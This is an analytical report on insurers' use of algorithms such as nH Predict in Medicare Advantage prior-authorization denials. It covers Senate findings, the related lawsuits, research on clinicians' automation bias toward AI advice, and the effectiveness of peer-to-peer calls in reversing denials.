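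| Insurer | Post-acute denial rate compared with overall rate, 2022 | Main change during the period studied |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | About 3 times as high (22.7% against 7.6%) | Post-acute denial rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022 |
| Humana | More than 16 times as high | Denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose 54% from 2020 to 2022 |
| CVS | About 3 times as high | Post-acute denial rate stayed fairly stable, but post-acute requests subject to prior authorization rose 57.5% from 2019 to 2022, while enrolment rose about 40% |

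These figures count denials before any appeal. Humana's ratio may partly reflect a low overall rate, and denial rates should be expected to differ between services because coverage criteria differ. UnitedHealthcare's increase is harder to explain in these ways. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022, while its overall rate, the only one it had to publish, barely changed.

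The subcommittee points out that the increase coincided with naviHealth's growing role and with several automation projects. The timing suggests a link, but there is good reason to doubt that nH Predict was the main cause. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose for all three types of facility, and the company says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals. It is also unclear when naviHealth took over the work. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began certain work for its plans in July 2019, while the subcommittee calls 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed nursing-facility requests. Both could be right if naviHealth took on the work in stages, but any comparison of denial rates before and after its arrival depends on which date is used.

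Better evidence comes from the period after May 2023, when coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization. If the software had been driving refusals of admission, they should then have become less common. According to the July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 12.9 percent in June 2024, slightly higher than in 2022. This suggests that removing one algorithm doesn't bring denials back down, though this is only one month of data and reviewers may have kept old habits. The figure doesn't cover decisions to end a stay that has already begun, for which naviHealth still uses the software.

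### Pressure on the people who decide

Humana's records show how denials can rise without software. In June 2020, four of seven Humana reviewers would have denied a sample request for admission to a long-term acute care hospital, and three would have approved it. In November and December 2021, the company held training sessions on these hospitals for more than 120 reviewers each. In both sessions, the answer given as correct for the sample case was denial, and the December slides stressed that such hospitals were a "high cost intervention". Compared with 2019, Humana's denial rate for these hospitals was about 14 percent lower in 2021 and 7 percent higher in 2022.

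Humana's materials reflected commonly used clinical guidelines, and some of its other training cases called for approval, so the sessions may have corrected a standard that had been too loose. Humana had also suspended some approval requirements during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, which complicates the comparison. But the episode shows that a reviewer who has read the whole file can still decide a close case the way her employer trained her to.

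CVS estimated in an October 2022 presentation that 225,000 denials of inpatient claims across its business had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Automating as many as 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. For 2019, CVS had projected 16 percent more requests for surgery and other procedures in the division that handled Medicare Advantage, with 9 percent fewer clinical staff to review them, or 28 percent more requests per staff member. It was also planning to automate some approvals, however.

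Some CVS managers linked reviewers' work to denials more directly. In January 2022, a senior employee proposed a goal for how often staff referred cases to physicians. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interprets the reply from the employee's manager as tying the success of the referral process to how often the physicians denied care. CVS also planned to judge a new review team partly by reductions in stays at nursing and rehabilitation facilities. The plan depended on the success of an AI programme for monitoring patients in nursing facilities, and CVS ended that programme in 2023. CVS said that reviewers could see the results of its predictive models but were not instructed to look at them or base decisions on them. These documents are good evidence of financial pressure, but they don't show how many decisions it changed.

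UnitedHealthcare's records describe something closer to a test of how software affects reviewers. In early 2021, the company tried out a model that approved some requests automatically and held others for human review. According to committee minutes, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. The company attributed the extra denials to evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If that is correct, the software made reviewers better informed. But they may also have taken a hold as a hint to deny the request. The committee tentatively approved the model.

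The same committee considered a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points clinicians to relevant evidence in a file. Internal testing found that it cut the average review by six to ten minutes, so the average review must have taken more than six minutes before, far longer than 1.2 seconds. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how long reviews took with the tool, but it counts against the broad claim that nobody at these companies reads the files.

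In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees also discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. They said the aim was to make the correct decision early, and they hoped to collect better clinical information at the start. That would help patients if the company did it for everyone, but the subcommittee suspected that the effort targeted cases likely to lead to an appeal. If so, patients too ill or confused to appeal would not benefit.

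### The lawsuits

Three proposed class actions challenge these practices. In Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, filed in federal court in California in 2023, two plan members allege that PxDx violates a state requirement for a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim. The complaint, as The Hospitalist describes it, cites the average of 1.2 seconds and closely follows ProPublica's wording, so it should not count as a second source for the figure.

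In Barrows v. Humana, the plaintiffs allege that Humana used nH Predict to deny care to Medicare Advantage members. Humana has had a contract with naviHealth since 2017, but the Senate investigators said their evidence did not show how far Humana used predictive software in denials. They found that under one Humana policy the company's own clinicians kept the authority to decide, while according to a related policy certain contractors might use artificial intelligence. From this wording, the investigators inferred that contractors may have had more freedom to make decisions without human involvement, but they did not document a case in which this happened.

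Carol Clemens's claim is part of Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the case because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare says in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company broke this promise by using nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the software had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

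The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce much of what an outsider would need to test its account. This includes documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. It also includes records since November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute STAT's report about targets. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the software's source code, data or underlying medical guidelines. The order expressly defers the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

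That question was still open in September 2026. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add to its defence, over an objection in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The plaintiffs have until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its promise about who makes decisions. Judge Tunheim dismissed the claims that would have required him to decide whether the patients were entitled to more care. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court could find that software made decisions in place of physicians without determining which denials were wrong.

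## Whether clinicians notice when an algorithm is wrong

The medical director may accept the software's mistake even if she opens Mrs Hall's file and has time to read it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Researchers measure it by giving people bad advice and counting how many follow it. Searches of PubMed and a large preprint archive turned up no such experiment on insurers' own reviewers. Most of the evidence comes from doctors making diagnoses.

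### Wrong advice from language models

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

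Half of the second group's advice was sound, so the averages understate the gap on the cases with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group scored about 62 percent on the flawed ones. This gap includes both harm from the wrong advice and the loss of help that correct advice would have given, because even a physician who ignored a wrong recommendation would tend to score lower than one who had received a correct one. The trial had no group working without advice, so the two effects cannot be separated.

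In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but it suggests that physicians can catch some errors they would otherwise miss if they are warned which recommendations might be wrong.

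Insurers' tools often show the reviewer passages from the record that support a finding. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a similar system that supports its answers with medical literature. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and its sources. The system made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the system's help, which led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

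In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the system's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged its sources generously.

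Even so, the result is worrying in Mrs Hall's case. The figure in her summary, that she can walk 150 feet, matches the clinic note it came from. A reviewer who checked the note would catch the mistake only if she noticed that it was written before Mrs Hall's fall.

A medical director signing a prepared denial is also in much the same position as a doctor approving a prepared letter. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 dealt with the errors inadequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an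 error. Still, 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

### Experience and explanations

Insurers could reply that their physicians are experienced, and experience does help. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

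| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misgraded more than half of those images. The table doesn't show how they would have done without the suggestions, and the wrongly labelled images may have been harder to grade. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion*, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

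Experience in the relevant specialty may matter more than years in medicine. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others. A medical director with long experience as a physician in another field could still know little about how far an 81-year-old typically walks four days after hip surgery.

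Explanations have helped less. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, while models trained to be biased lowered it by 11.3 points. Because this study measured accuracy without AI, which the Pakistani trial did not, it is better evidence that wrong advice damages a clinician's judgment.

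Some of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, and the difference from the 11.3 points lost without them could easily be chance. An explanation in plain words might work better, but a reviewer would still have to recognise that the stated reason was bad.

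### When people overrule the machine

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used government records to score each case from 1 to 20 for risk. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so some cases had appeared with the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for about 11,800 reports and compared them with what the screeners had done.

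The screeners had often recognized the errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The home visits largely supported their decisions. Among the families they visited in that score range, social workers accepted more than half of those with scores that were too low for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

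These workers had information that the software lacked. They had heard the caller's account, and they could open the county's database, which still had the correct entries where the software had zeros. They had also learned the job before the software arrived. Mrs Hall's reviewer has the 60 pages, which are roughly comparable to the database, but she has no equivalent of the call unless she talks to the hospital.

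The screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overscored families about as often as correctly scored ones. When the software wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they still opened one 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent of the time for all cases marked mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not establish why. One plausible reason is that screeners fear missing a child in danger far more than making an unnecessary visit, so they are more alert to scores that look too low. An insurance reviewer may have learned to worry more about paying for unnecessary care, which would make her less alert to a wrong denial.

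Some clinical trials also found little harm from wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 observations, or at most one for every ten wrong predictions. The 12 exclude cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway, so the rate among those who would otherwise have been right must be somewhat higher. Even so, the pathologists did far better than the radiologists.

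*A large language model for complex cardiology care* is also reassuring. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of a model's responses, and cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of them. But the cardiologists often described the fabrications as mild, and the 6.5 percent would not include any that they all missed.

Doctors also ignore good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 US physicians write treatment plans for real consultation cases. Access to a language model improved the plans, but the physicians frequently left out valuable recommendations the model had made, so they did not always defer to it. This is still compatible with automation bias if physicians tend to do whatever takes less work, since adding a recommendation to a treatment plan takes some effort and signing a denial that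 someone else has prepared takes almost none.

### Why a reviewer might go along with the error

The reviewer can deny Mrs Hall's stay just by signing, but to approve it she has to find the therapist's notes, compare the dates and explain why the software was wrong. *Black Box Warning*, a review written for infectious-disease doctors, argues that people often accept automated output because doing so is easiest. It cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. By that reasoning, a reviewer is less likely to check a finding deep in 60 scanned pages than one on the first page.

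A number on the screen can also act as an anchor, pulling later judgments towards it. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* suggests that a label such as "AI content: 87%" may influence a teacher before she has properly read the essay. A low approval score or a predicted stay of 16 days could have the same effect on a reviewer. If so, it would be safer to read the file before seeing the score, but the evidence on order is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The trial compared overall performance, however, so it does not show how the doctors handled wrong advice.

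Heavy workloads probably make this worse. MedPath's copy of the Pakistani trial's registry entry lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for efficiency among the likely causes of automation bias. The trial did not test those causes. Its physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, far longer than the seconds available for Cigna's batch denials, and they still did worse when the advice was wrong. More time might help a reviewer, but there is no reason to expect it to be enough.

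Reviewers may also stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The pathology trial is some evidence against this, since the AI was wrong only about 2 percent of the time, yet its errors rarely misled the pathologists. In coverage review, errors may not be rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the software sent 250 to clinicians, who should have approved 150 of them. A reviewer who knew this would treat a low score as weak evidence. But she can learn it only if someone tells her which of her denials were wrong, and probably nobody will when a patient doesn't appeal.

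Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an experiment in which ten people read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent, and eye tracking showed that readers examined those images slightly less closely. Where the tool had raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared the image more often than they had unaided. The study was small, but it suggests that people can dismiss a mark they can see and are much worse at searching where there is no mark. Mrs Hall's reviewer might question "150 feet" if she thought about it, but if the summary left out the therapist's assessment, she would see nothing odd on the screen.

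### A file already marked as failing

By the time a medical director sees Mrs Hall's case, both the software and a nurse have declined to approve it. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which simulates insurers' procedures to test AI systems, also places the nurse's review before the physician's. The physician may therefore start by asking whether there is a reason to reverse the decision, when she should ask whether Mrs Hall needs the care.

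Some suspicion of the requests that reach the reviewer is reasonable, since the software has already approved most of the sound ones. But she may count the same evidence several times. A failed criterion, a summary containing "150 feet" and a nurse's decision to refer the case can look like three separate reasons for refusal, when all three may come from the same outdated clinic note.

The people in this chain may also rely on one another. *Trust or Verify*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, names diffusion of responsibility as a possible contributor to automation bias. The nurse can assume that a physician will check the case, and the physician can assume that the nurse has read the records and that the patient can appeal.

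### How far the results apply to insurance

Coverage review is easier than diagnosis in some respects. The reviewer compares a record with written criteria, often the same criteria many times a day. A physician who handles only nursing-facility requests could learn which mistakes the software often makes. She is also deciding a real patient's case, and her name is on the letter. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias.

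But the doctors in these experiments had nothing obvious to lose by disagreeing with the computer. Insurance reviewers work for companies that save money on each denial, and the Senate investigators found signs of pressure on such staff. Where that pressure exists, it favors following the software's recommendation. Reviewers may also have heavier caseloads than the doctors in the experiments.

She also has less information than the clinicians in most of the experiments, who were given the images or case details they needed to spot the error. The results are therefore relevant to misread records like Mrs Hall's, but much less so to denials caused by facts missing from the file, which even an alert reviewer would not see. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) points out that the treating doctor's doubts can be missing too, because they reach the insurer only if someone passes them on. Error rates for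 such denials are probably higher than those in the experiments.

UnitedHealthcare's 2021 trial comes closest to a direct test of whether clinicians notice an algorithm's errors. Denials increased in the trial, but this could mean either that reviewers were better informed or that they deferred to the software.

This bias probably affects insurance reviewers too, since it affects radiologists, hospital doctors and even physicians trained to look out for it. How strongly it affects them is much less certain. Suppose the 150 wrongly held requests in the example all reach a reviewer with a recommendation to deny. If reviewers accepted one in ten of those recommendations, roughly the rate of harm in the pathology trial, 15 patients would be wrongly refused. If they deferred as often as the dermatology physicians who thought a source backed the wrong answer, close to 100 patients would be wrongly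 refused.

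## Peer-to-peer calls in practice

The child-welfare screeners who caught the software's mistakes had heard the caller's account as well as seen the score. A peer-to-peer call lets an insurer's physician hear from the patient's doctor in much the same way. Mrs Hall's doctor can use the call to correct the walking distance in her summary, but this will get her into a nursing facility only if the medical director still has the power to change the decision.

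### From the denial notice to the decision

The process starts when the insurer sends a denial or, under some plans, a warning that it intends to deny. In a hospital, the billing department often requests the call. *Insurance denials* (Fairchild, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) describes this in neonatal care, where insurers refuse to pay for particular treatments, hospital days or transfers.

Doctors can often arrange and finish a peer-to-peer call within seven days, according to *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, a guide to payment problems in one specialty. Insurers usually take 30 to 45 days to decide a written appeal, or 72 hours if they accept that it is urgent. So a call is attractive even to a doctor who expects to win an appeal.

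Some peer-to-peer calls come after weeks of delay that an approval can't undo. In *Fixing prior auth*, Henry (2024) reports for the AMA that Debra Patt, a breast oncologist in Texas, waited weeks for an insurer's physician to call back about a new drug combination for a patient with metastatic cancer. Patt gave the patient standard chemotherapy in the meantime, but it didn't help, and the patient later died. Patt thinks the call would have ended in approval, though nobody can know whether the newer drugs would have worked.

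Treating doctors used to make these calls, but many hospitals now use physician advisers, doctors who specialise in disputes with insurers and may never have met the patient. ICD10monitor's *Understanding the Art of the Deal*, written for hospital staff, explains that treating doctors are busy, don't know the insurer's rules and seldom prepare, and that in the author's experience they win less often. An adviser would know which criteria Mrs Hall has to meet. But he could correct the figure for her walking distance only if he had found the therapist's notes, whereas her own doctor has watched her try to walk.

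In KevinMD's *How to win peer-to-peer calls* (2026), an anonymous medical director who has taken thousands of these calls describes working from a checklist on a screen. The checklist comes from InterQual or MCG, two widely used sets of clinical criteria, or from the insurer's own policy. The director compares the criteria with the chart and with what the caller says, so a caller can add facts missing from the file. A doctor who gives the dates of six weeks of physical therapy and the measurements showing no improvement usually wins, while one who says that the patient has suffered for months usually loses. The director advises callers to ask at the start which criteria apply and, if they lose, to ask what evidence would change the result, so they know what to put in the appeal.

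The same director also admits that most callers lose. The director believes them and usually agrees with them clinically, "but that is not what the criteria ask for".

This suggests which mistakes a call can correct. Mrs Hall's doctor can supply a missing assessment or point to a newer note. He can also describe her home, though this helps only if the criteria cover it. But if the criteria are stricter than Medicare's rules, a medical director who follows the checklist will uphold the denial however well her doctor argues.

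### When the call cannot change the answer

Some commercial insurers offer no peer-to-peer calls, while others allow them only before an appeal or only after one, according to *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*. Filing an appeal immediately may therefore rule out a call under one plan but make one possible under another. Henry reports that about half of the states have rules on the process, with varying deadlines. When a commercial plan offers a call after a denial, its medical director can often reverse the decision without a formal appeal.

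In Medicare Advantage, a coverage decision is an "organization determination", and a member whose care is denied has a right to written notice and an appeal. By 2015, some plans had concluded that a peer-to-peer call could not change such a denial. AmeriHealth's *Peer-to-peer reconsideration requests for Medicare Advantage members* (2015) told doctors that they could discuss a denial with a medical director but would have to appeal to get it changed.

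The Medicare agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that some plans were refusing to cover hospital stays in progress and calling the refusal a "contractual denial" or a "payment decision", even though the hospital had not yet sent a bill. These plans argued that the patient could not appeal, because she would owe nothing extra. But such a refusal can affect the patient as well as the hospital's income, because some plans cover nursing care, meals or transport after discharge only for members who have had an approved inpatient stay. The agency's new rule confirmed that a coverage decision made while the patient is receiving care is an organization determination, which she can appeal.

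The rule strengthened patients' formal rights, but at least one insurer responded by weakening the call. From 1 January 2026, Priority Health's *Peer-to-peer update for Medicare inpatient acute authorizations* required calls about acute hospital stays to take place before the denial. If a request did not meet the InterQual criteria, the insurer would post a notice in its online portal and telephone the hospital once. The two sides then had to hold the call before the plan's 72-hour deadline for urgent requests. The insurer dropped the arrangement on 4 February, saying it had not managed to offer the calls consistently. Its physicians will still talk to a hospital after a denial, but the call is "informational only and cannot change the outcome".

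In ICD10monitor's *Medicare Advantage Peer-to-Peers, LTACH Transfers, and Outpatient Infusions*, Ronald Hirsch, a physician who works for a company that advises hospitals, describes a similar policy at an unnamed plan. Hospitals had 60 minutes to respond to a notice that appeared only in the plan's portal, so someone had to check the portal every half hour. That policy also lasted a month.

Priority Health says federal rules prevent it from changing a decision after it has mailed the denial letter. Hirsch asked the Medicare agency about such claims and published its reply in ICD10monitor's *Updates on Peer-to-Peers, Patient Notices, and Post-Acute Care*. The agency told him that the new rule did not prohibit voluntary calls, and that a plan may reopen a denial if it receives additional information and can then approve the case. This is Hirsch's own account of the reply, and he works for the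 hospitals' side. If his account is accurate, a plan that holds purely informational calls does so by choice. Its medical director could hear about the therapist's assessment by phone, reopen Mrs Hall's case and approve the stay that afternoon.

A peer-to-peer call doesn't use up the right to appeal. A hospital that missed Priority Health's short window for a call still had two levels of appeal. But a Medicare Advantage member has to appeal within 65 days of the date on the denial notice, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, and days spent waiting for a call count toward that limit.

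Calls held before a denial carry a different risk. Suppose the medical director persuades Mrs Hall's doctor that the request will fail, and the doctor withdraws it and sends her home with a visiting therapist. The plan hasn't denied anything, so she has no decision to appeal. She may not know the call took place.

### How often calls succeed

The best available studies of reversal rates are small and concern scans. *Patterns of Unnecessary Insurer Prior Authorization Denials* (2023) examined 957 orders for outpatient imaging at one cancer centre between October 2021 and March 2022. The patients had gastrointestinal, endocrine or skin cancers, and their surgeons wanted the scans to plan operations or monitor the disease. Insurers required prior authorization for 419 of the orders and denied 55. They reversed 32 of those denials, or 58 percent, after peer-to-peer calls. With so few denials,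 chance could have moved that figure by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

Some insurers denied none of the centre's requests, and one denied 57 percent. Aetna reversed all of its denials, while Cigna reversed half. Each of these percentages must rest on a handful of cases, so they are weak evidence of how the companies behave in general.

Hackensack Meridian Health's *Study Finds Nearly All Peer-to-Peer Reviews for CT and MRI Prior Authorization* (2024) reports an even higher success rate at an orthopaedic clinic. Over ten months, 62 patients had a CT or MRI scan denied by insurers that required a call. One insurer approved the scan before the call. Insurers reversed 58 of the other 61 denials, or 95 percent. Patients waited a median of nine days from the clinic visit to the call, and those with approved scans waited a median of 13.5 days from the visit to the imaging appointment.

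Fifty-one of the patients went on to have the scan, which confirmed the suspected diagnosis in 38. The surgeons evidently had good reason for their suspicions, but these results don't show whether the denials were wrong. A scan can confirm a torn ligament in a patient who, under the plan's rules, should have tried physical therapy first. In the other 13 patients, the scan may have been worth doing because it ruled something out.

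There is much less evidence for hospital admissions. *Understanding the Art of the Deal* describes peer-to-peer calls as the most common way to overturn a denial issued during a stay, but no independent study appears to have measured how often they work. In a larger study from radiation oncology, *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center*, insurers denied only 1.3 percent of more than 15,000 cases, or about 200. The researchers warn that their department's ability to overturn denials may not be typical, partly because hospitals differ in the staff they have for dealing with insurers.

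The anonymous medical director's claim that most callers lose seems inconsistent with these results. The director may handle harder cases than scans ordered by specialists, or may remember the failed calls best. One reviewer's recollection is weak evidence of how often calls succeed, but it is useful evidence of how reviewers decide them.

### Why insurers reverse so many denials

The oncology study defines an initial denial as unnecessary if the insurer reversed it after a call. This definition judges the insurer's first decision by its second, which can also be wrong. If a medical director approves a scan that doesn't meet the criteria because the surgeon is insistent, the study counts the original denial as unnecessary even though it was correct. The 23 denials upheld after a call count as necessary, but some may have been wrong, particularly if the reviewers upheld denials even when they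 agreed with the requested care, as the anonymous director does. The share of wrong denials among the 55 could therefore be higher or lower than 58 percent.

Calling a denial "unnecessary" also leaves open who could have prevented it. Suppose a surgeon's office leaves out the report of an earlier scan, the insurer refuses a new one, and the surgeon then reads the report aloud on the telephone. The denial was wrong because the patient was entitled to the scan, but no reviewer could have known this from the file. *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease* notes that denials sometimes result from simple information that was missed, and that insurers' automated criteria often leave no room for an explanation. On a call, the doctor can supply the information and explain the request. Insurers can fairly say that many reversals depend on information missing from the file, although insurers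 design the forms that doctors fill in.

If the information was in the file from the start, a reversal looks more like the correction of an error. Mrs Hall's case would count as a correction, because the therapist's notes were among the 60 pages.

Insurers may also approve requests because a doctor persists. *Outpatient facility-based order variation in combined imaging* describes an extreme case, a programme that handled imaging requests for Humana from 2013 to 2017. A doctor whose order did not seem justified had to discuss it with another physician but always received authorization, so approval after a call was not evidence that the scan was needed. Insurers that do deny requests make no such promise, but a medical director with a queue of calls may still find it easier to approve a scan than to argue. In the oncology study the average call took 33.5 minutes, so a doctor who is willing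 to make one shows some determination.

Doctors may also save their calls for the cases they expect to win. If a hospital contests 20 of 100 denials and wins 18, its success rate is 90 percent, but 82 denials still stand. Brundage Group's *Peer-to-Peer Reviews for Medical Necessity Appeals* therefore advises hospitals to track how many denials they pursue as well as how many they overturn. This selection probably explains little of the oncology result, which compares reversals with all 55 denials. It could explain more of the orthopaedic result, because the researchers enrolled patients whose denials required a call and would have missed any patients whose denials the surgeons simply accepted.

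A researcher would need the original file and a recording of the call to separate these explanations, because a count of reversals isn't enough. If the caller added nothing new, the reversal reflects either an earlier error or leniency, and an independent clinician could read the file to decide which. The orthopaedic figure is still hard for insurers to defend. Unless the clinic had dropped many weak requests, the denials prevented almost no scans and mostly made patients wait. That would be true whether the insurers had misread the files, failed to ask for the right documents or given in.

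### Whether the peer is a peer

Doctors often complain that the insurer's physician doesn't know their field. In the latest AMA survey, which asked 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025 (Medical Economics, 2026), 16 percent of those who take part in peer-to-peer calls said that the health plan's representative "often or always has the appropriate qualifications". The figure was also 16 percent in the 2024 survey and 15 percent in late 2023, as Henry (2024) reports in *Just 15% of doctors say prior auth “peers” deserve that title*. It had not risen since 2024, although insurers had promised six months before the latest survey that qualified clinicians would review denials.

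About seven in ten doctors in the 2024 survey chose one of the middle answers, "sometimes" or "rarely" (AMA), so the result doesn't mean that 84 percent consider the insurers' physicians unqualified. Doctors also had to decide for themselves which qualifications were appropriate. A surgeon may want to talk to another surgeon, while an insurer may think any physician can compare a record with a checklist. Doctors who have just lost an argument may also be inclined to blame the other physician's lack of knowledge.

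The AMA campaigns on this issue, so it has a stake in the answer. It has held since 2021 that the insurer's physician should have the expertise to treat the condition under review, and should normally decide by the end of the call, or within 24 hours if circumstances prevent that. More than half of states already regulate reviewers' qualifications in some way.

In the orthopaedic study, all of the insurers' reviewers were physicians, but none of those whose specialty was known was an orthopaedic surgeon, which supports the complaint. They still approved 95 percent of the scans, so a reviewer from another field can recognise a good case once a specialist explains it. An orthopaedic surgeon might have recognised it from the file and saved the patient a nine-day wait for the call. Expertise probably matters more when the criteria lag behind practice, as they may have done with Patt's new drug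 combination, because a reviewer who doesn't know the recent evidence has little basis for overriding the checklist.

### Reversals that nobody counts

Since March 2026, insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal insurance marketplace have had to publish figures on prior authorization. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) lists the required figures, which include the percentages of requests approved, denied, and approved after an appeal, but nothing on peer-to-peer calls.

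This leaves some reversals with no obvious place in the figures. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* reports 42,983 non-urgent requests, of which the insurer approved 40,522 and denied 2,461. Those two numbers add up to the total, so any denial that a call reversed must be counted in one of them, but a reader can't tell which. Depending on how the insurer counted it, the report omits either the original denial or its reversal.

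Reopening a case creates the same problem. Canopy Health's policy *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions for Medicare Advantage Members* treats reopening as separate from an appeal. If a plan took Hirsch's advice and reopened Mrs Hall's case after a call, she would get her stay, but the reversal might not appear among the plan's appeals.

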